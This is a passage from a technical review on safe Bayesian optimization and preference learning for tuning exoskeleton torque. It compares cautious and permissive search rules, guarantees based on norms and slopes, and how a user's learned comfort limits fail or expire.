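P(a) is the predicted preference for setting a, and Mⱼ(a) is the predicted improvement in measure j over walking without stimulation. A measure lowers the score if it gets worse and has no effect if it improves. The weight wⱼ is how much measure j contributes to predicting preference, σⱼ is its normal variation, and α is the overall strength of the penalty. With ten measures, choosing settings by this score raised the median preference score to 0.55, from −0.12 for settings chosen on the measures alone. The best setting scores 1 on this preference scale, and the measures did not get worse overall. Choe and colleagues calculated these results from models of existing data, and no patient has walked with the chosen settings.

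The weights are a poor guide to safety because they depend only on how well each measure helps predict the person's preferences. Pressure on a numb calf would get almost no weight, although it could matter most. To protect tissue, designers would have to choose the measures and their limits on medical grounds.

The actual limit in this experiment came from a simpler procedure. Before the trials, the researchers found the strongest stimulation each person could tolerate when it started early in the step and when it started late, then drew a straight line between the two that no setting could exceed. The same procedure could set the hypothetical user's torque limit from one early and one late peak, provided that a few trials with peak times in between confirm that the limit follows a straight line.

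### Learning the limit directly from labels

Unlike a constraint, a penalty lets a large enough gain in preference outweigh some harm. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a simulated car has to hold its speed without getting too close to other vehicles. When three vehicles block the road, the car trained with a penalty tries to squeeze between them to keep its speed, while the car with a constraint stops. The constraint also carried over to a new goal without retuning. Similarly, a therapist who switches from tuning an assistive robot for speed to tuning it for comfort would want to keep the limit she has already learned.

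Their algorithm assumes that the goal is known and only the constraint has to be learned. It keeps a list of options that would beat the best one known to be acceptable, but that might not be acceptable themselves. It asks only questions that reduce its uncertainty about these options, and stops when the list is empty. This avoids many questions, because it doesn't need to learn whether a setting is tolerable if nobody would choose it. Options near the boundary of what is acceptable need more answers. In the worst case, the number of answers grows with the inverse square of the distance to the boundary, so halving the distance quadruples the number.

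In the driving simulator, with simulated yes-or-no answers, the algorithm needed about 100,000 answers to guarantee that it had found the right controller. With narrower error margins, chosen by trial and error, it found the right one after about 1,000 answers, but without the guarantee. It could also try unacceptable options while learning, since nobody was in the car. When Lindner and colleagues restricted a similar method to options already known to be acceptable, it took far longer on a simple problem and got stuck on the others. An exoskeleton needs the same restriction, and its user can give perhaps 30 answers.

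A label may also cover a whole stretch of behaviour. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) studied reinforcement learning in which an evaluator calls a stretch unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. The probability that a stretch is safe is then the product of the probabilities for its moments, which shrinks quickly as the stretch gets longer. If each of 120 strides is 99% likely to be safe, the whole walk has only a 30% chance of being safe. Such small probabilities make training unstable, so the method gives every moment the label of its stretch and classes a moment as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

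With enough correct labels, this method can mistake a safe moment for an unsafe one but never the reverse, which is the safer error for the user. That guarantee fails if users under-report pain, because a stretch labelled safe can then include a painful moment. The method has not yet been tested for this problem, since a script supplied all the labels, about 1,950 in one comparison. In tasks where the danger was brief, Chirra and colleagues also had to label every moment.

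The hypothetical user's therapist can avoid most of this difficulty by keeping the torque constant within each exposure, so that each label applies to one setting. Soreness that builds up over an hour is harder to attribute to a single setting. If the user complains only at the end of a session that used 8, 9 and 10 N·m, the cautious choice is to count the complaint against all three, then test them again on separate days, starting with the lowest.

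## Choosing the next setting without crossing the limit

Any estimate of a user's limit is uncertain, so software that picks the next setting needs a rule for how much uncertainty to accept. A cautious policy tries a setting only if it is safe under a pessimistic estimate of the limit, while a permissive policy tries any setting that is safe under an optimistic one. The choice of policy matters most in the first few trials, when the two estimates are far apart.

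### Two rules for admitting a setting

Let μ(x) be the model's prediction of how acceptable setting x is, σ(x) the standard deviation of that prediction, and h the lowest acceptable value. The cautious rule admits x only if

μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h,

and the permissive rule admits it if

μ(x) + λσ(x) > h.

The left-hand sides are the bottom and top edges of the shaded band around the model's curve, and β and λ set the band's width. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, uses the cautious rule. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) extended SafeOpt to several safety limits at once. ROIAL, the method Li and colleagues used to map gait preferences on Atalante, uses the permissive rule.

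If λ is negative, the permissive rule becomes a mild version of the cautious one. Cosner and colleagues set λ to −0.5 in Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, their algorithm for the four-legged robot.

If the prediction errors follow a normal curve, β and λ each correspond to a minimum probability that a setting is acceptable. With β at 2, the value in Berkenkamp's experiments, that minimum is 97.7%. With λ at 0.45, the value Li and colleagues used on people, it is about 33%, so a gait can remain available even when the model predicts that it is probably unacceptable.

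The table applies these probabilities to the hypothetical hip exoskeleton user after she has said "fine" at 8 and 10 N·m. It uses the same five possible limits as the earlier calculation.

| Rule | Required chance that a torque is within her limit | Highest torque admitted | Chance of discomfort there |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 97.7% | 10 N·m | 12% |
| Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, λ = −0.5 | 69% | 12 N·m | 30% |
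| ROIAL on people, λ = 0.45 | 33% | 14 N·m | 56% |

The cautious rule is right when a single bad exposure could injure the user, or when she might not notice that it was bad. The permissive rule is defensible if the outer limits already exclude anything that could injure her, exposures are short, and she can feel a problem and stop. Atalante's gaits roughly met these conditions, because software had computed them to be dynamically stable before anyone tried them and the three participants had no disability.

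Even the cautious rule allows some risk on each trial. If 30 settings in a row each had a 2.3% chance of being unacceptable, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one bad exposure would be about 50%. In SafeOpt's theory, β therefore grows with the number of trials so that the safety guarantee covers all of them together. Berkenkamp and colleagues found that this could be too conservative to be practical and kept β fixed, which roughly limits the risk per trial instead.

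### Seed, expansion and optimization

SafeOpt starts from the safe seed, here 6 N·m, because a model without data can't rule out that any given setting is unacceptable. After each exposure, the software updates the model and works out which new settings to admit. The original version also assumes that acceptability can fall by no more than L for each unit of change in the setting. It admits a new setting x′ if some setting x in the safe set satisfies

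l(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h,

where l(x) is the bottom edge of the band at x.

Suppose that at 10 N·m the user's comfort score is at least 0.6 above the threshold and that it falls by at most 0.2 per N·m. At 13 N·m, the score is still no lower than the threshold (0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0), so the rule allows settings up to 13 N·m. It excludes 14 N·m, where the score could be 0.2 below the threshold. The extra 3 N·m depend entirely on the assumed maximum rate of decline, L. If the score actually fell by 0.4 per N·m, the user's limit could be as low as 11.5 N·m. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped this assumption in their experiments and used only the bottom edge of the band, because a wrong L can make the search too conservative or unsafe.

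To expand the safe set, the software chooses among "expanders", the admitted settings that could admit new ones if the result were as good as the top edge of the band allows. It tries the expander with the widest band, which is usually near the edge of the safe set. For example, if the user walks at 13 N·m and the bottom edge of the band there rises to 0.2 above the threshold, 14 N·m joins the safe set, but no setting joins if the bottom edge stays at the threshold. Expansion ends when the bands at all the expanders are narrower than a chosen tolerance.

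This tolerance can stop the search well short of the true limit. Suppose the torques are 1 N·m apart, the tolerance is 0.1, and the user's score actually falls by only 0.1 per N·m, from 0.6 at 10 N·m. Her score then reaches the threshold of 0 at 16 N·m, which is her limit. But the search is guaranteed to add the next torque only if the score at the one below it is at least 0.3 above the threshold, which covers the tolerance and the assumed drop of 0.2. Her score is 0.3 at 13 N·m and 0.2 at 14 N·m, so the search is guaranteed to reach only 14 N·m.

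Optimization searches the safe set for the setting she likes best. SafeOpt does this while expanding the set. In each trial, it considers the settings that could enlarge the safe set and those that could still be the best, and tries the one with the most uncertain estimate. StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), finishes expanding first, then picks the safe setting with the highest upper bound on how much she might like it. In simulations on grids of 625 settings, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best settings sooner.

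Separating the two stages suits work with people because the therapist can ask only about comfort at first, then ask which of two settings is better. But the user spends her first exposures near the limit of what she tolerates, including at torques she might never choose. If she likes 9 N·m best, she gains nothing from finding out whether 14 N·m is bearable. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention a later method that checks whether a setting is safe only when this is needed to find a better one, which would be easier on her.

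Searches that favour uncertain settings can also keep returning to the borders of the permitted range after they have stopped learning much there. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, simulated patients receiving brain stimulation with two adjustable parameters. When the effect of the stimulation was small compared with the noise in the responses, standard Bayesian optimization sampled the borders too often and frequently missed the best setting. A model that avoided the borders did much better. The simulations gave the software the true safety boundary, so they tested only how well it found good settings. For an exoskeleton wearer, repeated trials at the upper border would also cause discomfort.

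### How many trials caution takes

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested SafeOpt on a small drone, tuning two numbers in its flight controller. "Unsafe" meant flying significantly worse than with the starting controller. In 30 test flights, the software never tried a setting that scored below the safety threshold. It first tried settings close to the starting ones, then spread out, and finally concentrated on the best region. But cameras tracked the drone, so each flight gave a precise score, which contains much more information than a person's comfort label would.

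They also let the model apply results from one condition to another, such as a different flying speed. This requires at least one setting known to be safe in the new condition. If there is none, the software has to stop and request expert input. Before the hypothetical user walks faster, her therapist should likewise choose a torque known to be acceptable at the faster speed.

In a much longer test of StageOpt, Sui and colleagues looked for spinal cord stimulation that improved grip in one patient paralyzed in all four limbs. They ran 564 trials over 10 weeks. A 32-electrode array delivered the stimulation, and bad patterns could be painful. The algorithm chose the electrode patterns using the patient's preferences, while the team searched exhaustively through a narrow range of frequencies and strengths.

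The algorithm sampled no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice. This is encouraging evidence that a cautious search can work on a person, but we can't tell from one patient how often it would fail on others. The method also assumes that a person's responses stay the same, which may not hold over ten weeks.

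A typical exoskeleton session allows only 20 to 50 comparisons. Liu and colleagues, for example, used 20 to tune six parameters. If each comparison counted as one trial, 400 trials would take 8 to 20 sessions. The hypothetical user would need far fewer trials, because going from 6 to 14 N·m in steps of 1 N·m takes only eight new settings, whereas 32 electrodes can form an enormous number of patterns. The cautious approach is therefore practical for one or two risky parameters but probably too slow for six.

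Simulations in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) support the same conclusion. Each method had ten trials per parameter, on problems with one to eight parameters. When the model's assumptions were correct, SafeOpt rarely tried an unacceptable setting, but it explored too little to find better settings than random search did.

### Permissive searches

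Li and colleagues designed ROIAL to learn how a user feels about the whole range of acceptable gaits, rather than just find the best one. They divided the four gait parameters into 10, 7, 5 and 5 values, which gives 1,750 possible gaits. Each of the three participants did 30 training trials and 10 validation trials, without being told when validation began.

ROIAL has no safe seed, and it picked each participant's first gait at random. In each later trial, the software drew 500 gaits at random and discarded any that failed the permissive rule, with the line between "very bad" and "bad" as the threshold. From the rest, it chose the gait with the largest value of

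(uncertainty about the user's answer) − (uncertainty that would remain if her true preferences were known).

It therefore favoured gaits for which the model could not predict the participant's answer but the participant would probably be sure of it. The participant labelled each gait and could also compare it with the previous one. "Very bad" was reserved for a gait that felt unsafe or intolerable, "neutral" meant that they would be willing to try it again, and "good" meant that they would happily walk with it for a long time.

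In the validation trials, most predictions were within one category of the participant's actual label. That is a lenient standard for safety, because predicting "bad" for a gait that felt "very bad" would meet it. The team also did not test gaits that the model predicted would be very bad, so the trials could reveal gaits it had wrongly accepted but not those it had wrongly excluded.

The choice of λ is harder to justify. In Li and colleagues' simulations, lowering λ reduced the number of visits to unacceptable settings. With λ at −0.45, the software predicted preferences about as well as when it could sample any setting, and it predicted labels within the acceptable region slightly better. With human users, however, the team set λ to +0.45, which keeps doubtful gaits available for longer and so leads to more exposures to unacceptable ones.

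Li and colleagues tolerated an occasional bad gait, and they may also have wanted to explore more widely, because each person tried less than 2% of the gaits and some simulations ran for 240 trials. But their results are a good reason to try a negative λ with the next users, starting from a gait known to be comfortable. People with complete paralysis would need more protection than that.

Safety-Aware LineCoSpar combines the same test with LineCoSpar's search along random lines, and needs only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe". It draws one plausible set of preferences from the model and, among the settings that pass the test, picks the one that ranks highest under those preferences. Cosner and colleagues tried three settings per round, in 30 simulated rounds, 7 indoors on the real robot and 3 outdoors. The final setting got the robot past obstacles, whereas in simulation a setting based on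 worst-case assumptions had left it stuck. There were minor safety violations along the way. Because 90 of the 120 trials were simulated, most of the early mistakes did not happen on the real robot. Exoskeleton researchers could do the same only to the extent that they can simulate what a wearer finds uncomfortable.

Menn and colleagues' own method, CrashPBO, requires even less from the user. She compares settings and reports a "crash" whenever one is completely unacceptable, either because something failed or because she strongly disliked it. The software then adds artificial comparisons in which the crashed setting loses to every setting that has not crashed, which steers the search away from similar settings.

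In simulations, about half of all settings were unacceptable. When the software compared each new setting with the best one so far, crash reports reduced the crash rate from 30% to 11% of trials, a drop of 63%. When it compared two new settings each time, the crash rate without reports was only 18%, so the benefit over the best method without reports is less than 63%. In a test on a real pendulum that had to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 attempts failed with crash reports and 8 of 20 failed without them.

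For an exoskeleton, CrashPBO would be a sensible way to use a stop button while tuning for preference. It does not protect the user from the first bad setting in any region. Like any method based on comparisons alone, it also can't determine where the user's limit is. Menn and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees safety.

### A guarantee that covers only the total

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, published in October, offer a guarantee that needs only comparisons. A dueling bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly shows someone two options and learns from which one they prefer. Theirs also has a baseline, a trusted option that it must not fall far behind. Each option's score s is its probability of beating the best one available, so no score can exceed one half. At every point, the options shown so far must satisfy

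Σ max{s(xᵢ), s(yᵢ)} ≥ (1 − α) Σ s(bᵢ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two options in round i, bᵢ is the baseline, and α is the permitted shortfall.

The guarantee applies only to the better option in each pair. If 8 N·m is the baseline, a comparison between 8 and 15 N·m satisfies it no matter how bad 15 N·m feels. This makes sense for two search results, because a reader can ignore the worse one, but an exoskeleton wearer has to walk with both settings.

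The guarantee also covers the running total rather than each round. If the baseline's score is 0.4 and α is 5%, each comparison that includes the baseline adds a credit of at least 0.4 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.02. A comparison between two terrible settings, with scores near zero, uses up about 0.38 of that credit. After 19 comparisons that include the baseline, the rule would therefore allow one that exposes the user to two terrible settings.

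Deb and colleagues tested their algorithms in simulations of 10,000 rounds. In one set, an ordinary algorithm stayed below the required level for roughly the first 100 rounds, while the conservative one never fell below it on average. An exoskeleton session would end before reaching 100 rounds. Deb and colleagues leave a stricter version, in which every pair must meet the required level, for future work. Even that version would not protect the user from the worse setting in a pair unless both settings had to meet the level.

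One part of the method is still useful for exoskeletons. When the algorithm has no credit left, it compares the baseline with an option it can learn from, because comparing the baseline with itself would reveal nothing. A therapist could similarly compare each new setting with one the user has already accepted, which would halve the number of new settings the user has to try. In Menn's simulations, comparing each new setting with the best so far also led to the fewest crashes.

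### Simpler methods

When only one parameter is risky, raising it in small steps achieves much of what SafeOpt does. The therapist raises the torque by a fixed amount each time the user says "fine" and stops at the first complaint, much as the experimenters did in the first session of *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*. The method needs no model, and the torque is never more than one step above the last level the user accepted.

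The hypothetical user can still go past her limit because her answers are noisy. Suppose her limit is 12 N·m and she answers according to the earlier formula. If she starts at 6 N·m and goes up by 1 N·m at a time until she complains, she has a 30% chance of reaching at least 13 N·m and an 8% chance of reaching at least 14. If she reports only 70% of her discomfort, these chances rise to 46% and 22%. Small steps therefore make her cross the limit less suddenly, but they don't cap how far past it she may go.

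The change from one setting to the next should also be gradual. In *Reducing the muscle activity of walking using a portable hip exoskeleton*, an algorithm tuned the torque between 0 and 10 N·m, and two participants felt the jumps in torque as a sudden drag on the thigh. The software can blend the old torque into the new one over several strides, as long as someone tells the user that a change is coming, because she might otherwise miss a slow increase.

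A staircase keeps going after the first complaint. The torque goes up after each "fine" and down after each complaint, and the limit is estimated from where it settles. If the steps up and down are equal, it settles where the user complains half the time, which is far too often for this purpose. Larger steps down make it more comfortable. With steps of 0.5 N·m up and 2 N·m down, it settles where the chance p of a complaint satisfies

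2p = 0.5(1 − p),

which gives p = 20%. For a user with a limit of 12 N·m, that is about 10.6 N·m. A staircase is less easily misled by one odd answer than a single series of upward steps, but it works by making the user uncomfortable again and again. It is suitable only where mild discomfort is harmless, and a few reversals are enough.

A continuous ramp is faster. In the pain test in *Psychological Profiling and Quantitative Sensory Testing Parameters*, a cuff around the calf tightened by 1 kPa per second, up to a safety limit of 100 kPa. Participants rated the pain as it grew and pressed a stop button when it became intolerable. Yandell and colleagues used a similar off-switch but asked people to press it before they became too uncomfortable, which is a better instruction for tuning. Because a ramp measures only what someone tolerates for a few seconds, its result should be treated as an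 upper bound on the limit for longer walks.

Users can also adjust the setting themselves. In *Compensating elastic faults in a torque-assisted knee exoskeleton*, participants used a touchpad to find a level of support that was "noticeable but comfortable". They did this three times, starting from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 N·m per kilogram in random order. Varying the starting level can show whether it affects the choice. If a user's limit is unknown, though, every start should be low, since 0.3 N·m per kilogram is already 21 N·m for a 70 kg person.

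People seem to be fairly careful when they are in control. In *A Biomimetic Gaze Control to Restore Head-Neck Movements* (2026), participants used sliders to tune a neck exoskeleton that turns the head to follow the eyes. They generally chose a lower velocity setting, possibly out of caution, though fatigue or getting used to the robot could also explain it. One participant explored until the fourth trial and had settled by the twelfth. Such caution makes bad exposures less likely, but the user may never try a setting that would suit her better.

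Designers can also avoid the problem by allowing only a narrow range of mild settings, as Ramella and colleagues did when they kept peak torque between 5 and 8 N·m. That works if modest assistance is enough and the designers don't need to know the user's limit.

### Which method to use

| Method | How it chooses the next setting | What protects the user on each trial | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
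| Narrow fixed range | Anything within the range | The range itself | Modest assistance is enough |
| Small upward steps | One step up after each "fine" | Small steps and her own complaints | One risky parameter, such as torque |
| Staircase | Up after "fine", further down after a complaint | Small steps, but it crosses the limit repeatedly | Answers are noisy and mild discomfort is harmless |
| User-held control | The user decides | Her own caution and the outer limit | She can feel the load and adjust one or two parameters |
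| SafeOpt or StageOpt | Only settings whose bottom edge clears the threshold | The cautious rule, if the model is right | A bad exposure could injure, and there is time for many trials |
| ROIAL or Safety-Aware LineCoSpar | Any setting not yet judged too likely to be bad | Little at first, more as labels accumulate; a negative λ helps | Several parameters, with bad settings that are unpleasant but harmless |
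| CrashPBO | The most promising setting, avoiding those similar to past crashes | Nothing until a crash has happened nearby | Tuning for preference within limits known to be safe |
| Conservative dueling bandits | A new pair if the running total allows it, otherwise the baseline and one other | No guarantee for a single setting | Long series of choices between harmless options |

Only the fixed range and the cautious searches are suitable for a user who cannot feel the load, with measured pressure used instead of comfort labels.

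The hypothetical user's therapist can combine several of these methods. She raises the torque in steps of 1 N·m and uses the model only to reject a step, not to justify a larger one. After the user reports "fine" at 8 and 10 N·m, the model's estimated chance of discomfort is 20% at 11 N·m and 30% at 12 N·m. If the therapist considers 20% too high, she can repeat 10 N·m before trying 11 N·m.

Once the therapist has found the user's torque limit at the current timing, she lowers the torque to 8 N·m and tries a slightly later peak, comparing each new timing with the one the user has already accepted. She then raises the torque again in small steps, because the earlier limit applies only to the old timing. The user could then reach 13 N·m with a later peak, a setting that a search over torque alone would miss.

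## How a learned limit goes wrong and how to check it

A search can end without a complaint and still leave the user with the wrong limit. The software may have assumed that her comfort falls more gradually than it does. A limit that was right can also become outdated as her body, her shoes and the way she walks change.

### What the safety proofs assume

SafeOpt, the cautious search from the previous section, comes with a proof that it will almost never try an unacceptable setting. The proof needs an upper bound on the norm of the safety function g. The norm measures roughly how strongly and abruptly g varies, so a comfort score that drops suddenly as torque increases has a larger norm than one that declines smoothly.

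The bound determines how wide the band around the model's prediction has to be. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, calculate the width as βσ(x), with

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ) / δ)).

Here B is the bound on the norm, R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance the model assumes, I is the identity matrix, K holds the covariances between the settings tried so far, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. If B is too small, the band is too narrow and the software accepts settings it should reject.

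Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of skipped this calculation and fixed β at a convenient value such as 2, 3 or 4. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2 and 3 are still the usual choices, and that a fixed value often invalidates the guarantee but may still make the search usefully cautious.

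With β set to 2, the band contains the true value at any one setting about 95% of the time if the errors are normally distributed. However, the proof requires the whole true curve to stay inside the band. When Fiedler and colleagues tested 100 random curves with 10,000 noisy data sets each, the curve left the band somewhere in 27% of cases on average.

Even a properly calculated β depends on B, which nobody knows for a person's comfort. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no practical way to get a number from ordinary engineering knowledge. Trial and error won't work either, because the search has to be safe from its first trial.

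### How often the guarantee failed in simulation

To test the effect of a wrong bound, Fiedler and colleagues ran each version of the search 10,000 times on each of 100 random curves. The curves had one adjustable parameter and a norm of 10, and each run had 20 trials. The last column gives the quality of the final setting, where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible setting.

| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst curve | Runs that never got started | Final quality |
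|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm bound (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, the proposed replacement | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

The worst curve matters more than the average for an assistive device. With β fixed at 2, about 4% of all runs were unsafe, but more than a quarter were unsafe for one curve. A clinic could see good results with most users and still repeatedly expose one unusual user to settings she can't tolerate. A wider bound prevents this but often keeps the search from starting.

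The model's length scale can also be wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made it four times too long, so that each answer carried over too far, roughly a tenth of runs were unsafe. (They give 12.57% for all runs but 9.43% for the worst curve, and these can't both be right.)

Noise is another weak point. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) point out in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* that most of these methods assume that very large errors are rare and that the typical error is the same size at every setting. A user's answers could easily break both assumptions, for example if she is consistent at low torques but erratic when a strong push frightens her. Their method allows for such noise, but the designer has to know its distribution well enough to generate realistic examples.

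### Using a maximum slope instead

The replacement in the table, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), uses the Gaussian process only to decide which settings are worth trying. A separate rule decides which are safe. After a reading y at setting x, it admits another setting x′ if

y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible error in a reading and L, called the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest possible slope of g. The proof takes two steps. The true value at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L · |x − x′| on the way to x′, so the value at x′ is at least h. If E and L are right, this always holds, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability. The designer can also adjust β freely to improve the search, because β no longer affects safety.

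Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that E and L are unknown too, and that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. In the simulations, LoSBO received a slope 10% above the value calculated from the test curve, a value nobody could calculate for a person. Fiedler and colleagues also rule out estimating L from trials, because those trials would have to be safe before L was known. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest getting L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

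The objection is fair, but a slope is still easier to judge than a norm, because a therapist can sensibly discuss how much worse an extra 1 N·m could feel but has no such intuition for a norm.

The original SafeOpt needs L as well, and the example from the previous section shows what happens when L is too low. The user's comfort score at 10 N·m was at least 0.6 above the threshold, and the software assumed that it could fall by at most 0.2 per N·m, so it admitted 13 N·m. If her comfort really falls by 0.4 per N·m, her score at 13 N·m could be

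0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6,

which is as far below the threshold as 10 N·m was above it. The software might also go straight to 13 N·m, because it tends to try settings near the edge of the safe set.

Small steps would limit the damage. At 11 N·m, the user's score would still be 0.2 above the threshold, but it would have dropped by 0.4 in one step, twice the assumed maximum. With a precise score, the therapist would see that the assumption was wrong before the user experienced an unacceptable torque. With noisy ratings, the therapist might miss this, but the score at 12 N·m would be only 0.2 below the threshold.

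LoSBO works poorly with comfort labels because errors in the labels are so large. Suppose the labels count as 0 for "very bad", 1 for "bad", 2 for "neutral" and 3 for "good", with the threshold at 1. If the user might rate a setting two categories too high, a rating of "good" guarantees only a true value of 3 − 2 = 1. That just meets the threshold, so LoSBO accepts the setting she has just tried and nothing beyond it. Errors endanger her only when the rating is too high, as happens when she under-reports discomfort, since complaining too much only lowers her limit.

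Measured pressure suits the method much better. Suppose a pad at the edge of her cuff reads 10 kPa at 10 N·m, its error is at most 1 kPa, and the cap is 16 kPa. The earlier estimate was that each newton-metre adds about 0.7 kPa at the most heavily loaded pad. If the therapist doubles this to be cautious, the rule permits an increase of

(16 − 10 − 1) / 1.4 ≈ 3.6 N·m,

or up to 13 N·m in whole steps. She should still go up by 1 N·m at a time, because a slipping strap can shift the load suddenly, perhaps to a spot without a pad.

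### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues kept the norm but had the software estimate it during the search. After each trial, the software generates 1,000 random curves that fit the readings so far and calculates the norm of each. It then uses one of the largest norms as its bound. As readings accumulate, the random curves differ less, so the bound gets tighter.

In a test on 200 artificial curves, the estimate was too low for only two. In another example, where the true norm was 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings when given a bound of 1 and failed to find the best setting in time when given a bound of 25. The new method stayed safe and found the best setting. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of which were unsafe.

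The guarantee assumes that the norm of the real curve comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random curves. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this builds in a prior belief about the unknown function. That belief may be good enough for most users, but it is likely to fail for someone whose comfort drops sharply when a strap slips, if none of the random curves contains such a drop.

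Researchers from both sides of this disagreement have since worked on the norm together. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain that a finite set of readings, taken alone, gives only a lower bound on the norm. Their method extrapolates from how that bound grows as readings are added. In tests where the true norm was known, its upper estimate was too low only once, by less than 0.01%. But the method used up to 513 noise-free readings for one parameter, and an exoskeleton user can give perhaps 30 noisy answers. It also requires every setting to be safe to sample, including those the user needs protection from.

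*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) makes sudden drops easier to handle. The designer chooses a family of random curves, which may include jumps, and the band runs from the lowest to the highest sampled curve at each setting. For an exoskeleton, the family could include users whose straps slip at various torques. The guarantee would then cover slipping straps, but not a problem the designer hadn't thought of.

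None of these papers tested its method on people. Until someone does, a therapist should treat the model's estimate that a setting is safe with 97.7% probability as a reason to consider that setting, and rely on the outer limit, small steps and measured loads for protection.

### Why searches crowd the edges

Even when the software knows the true limit, it may keep testing settings there for no good reason. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge showed how this happens in simulations of brain stimulation. A setting at the edge of the range has tested neighbours only on the inside, so the model is less certain about it than about a setting in the middle. A search that favours uncertain settings then keeps choosing the edge. The imbalance gets worse with more parameters and with models that assume a smoother response.

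The problem was greatest when the stimulation's effect was small compared with the noise. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge measured this ratio with Cohen's d, the average change divided by the standard deviation of single measurements. In 42 published studies of stimulation and drugs, d averaged 0.42, and about a third of the values were below 0.2. Each simulated search had eight sessions of 150 trials. When d was above 0.3, every standard method found a setting with over 80% of the best possible effect. When d was 0.1, the best of these methods reached only 22%.

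Comfort ratings may be just as noisy. In El Husaini's ankle exoskeleton experiment, two ratings of the same setting could differ by about as much as the ratings of the best and worst settings.

Dastin-van Rijn and Widge combined two remedies. They used a Gaussian process whose uncertainty is zero at the edges of the range, so the search gains nothing by going there. They also stretched the range mathematically so that the curved safety boundary lay along its edge, where the uncertainty is zero too. With both changes, the best result at a d of 0.1 rose from 22% to 70%. Early in the search, the rise was from 7% to 65%.

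*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* reported more encouraging results for standard methods in a live experiment with one parameter. In all six rats, the search settled on a stimulation strength similar to the one found by testing the whole range. But this was an easier case, because a single parameter has only two edges.

The edges matter for harm because the dose is highest at one of them. In the simulations, samples at the edges would have been mostly useless (no stimulation) or unpleasant (too much). For the hypothetical user, suppose the highest permitted torque is 10 N·m and her limit in the earlier formula is 12 N·m. She would then report discomfort in about 12% of exposures at 10 N·m but only 2% at 8 N·m, so moving ten exposures from 8 to 10 N·m would raise the expected number of complaints from 0.2 to 1.2. It would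 also put more load on the same patch of skin.

The remedy suits a search for the setting she likes best within a known limit. It is unsuitable for finding the limit itself, because it removes the model's uncertainty at the boundary, where that search needs it. It also can't find her best setting if that setting lies on the boundary.

### How a correct limit expires

A limit learned in one session reflects the user's body and the straps she was wearing at the time. Afterward, what she reports and what her tissue can bear may change in different directions.

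| Change | Torque she reports as tolerable | Load her body can bear |
|---|---|---|
| Getting used to the device | Usually rises | Little change at first |
| Tiredness during a session | Usually falls | Falls, as she recovers less well from a stumble |
| Swelling under a strap | Usually falls | Less torque, because the strap already presses harder |
| Skin or muscle damage from an earlier session | No change until soreness appears | Falls |
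| Gradual loss of feeling | Rises | Same or lower |
| Loss of muscle or bone | May not change | Falls |
| New shoe, strap or task | Either way | Either way |

Adaptation is the best-documented change. In Yandell's pulling experiment, average comfort limits rose with practice. A rise is a good reason to allow more torque only if the user has learned to move with the device, but she may just have stopped noticing the strap.

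Swelling can use up the safety margin even if the settings stay the same. If a leg swells during the afternoon, the strap gets tighter. By the earlier estimate, this can add about as much pressure as the motor does at the outer limit. With a prosthesis, the residual limb can also shrink, which lets it move in the socket and rub.

Some damage appears only after the session ends. Muscle soreness often peaks a day or two after exercise, and pressure damage deep under the skin can take two or three days to show as a dark or discoloured patch. By then, the software has recorded the exposure as "good". The therapist must be able to change that label, or the model will continue to count a harmful session as evidence of safety.

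Disease can make a user's reports misleading over months. A person with diabetes who gradually loses feeling in her legs will complain less, just like someone getting used to the device. When tolerance rises, the therapist should repeat the sensation test to tell the two apart. A user with a progressive muscle disease may want more help as her legs weaken, but a mistimed push also becomes more likely to make her fall.

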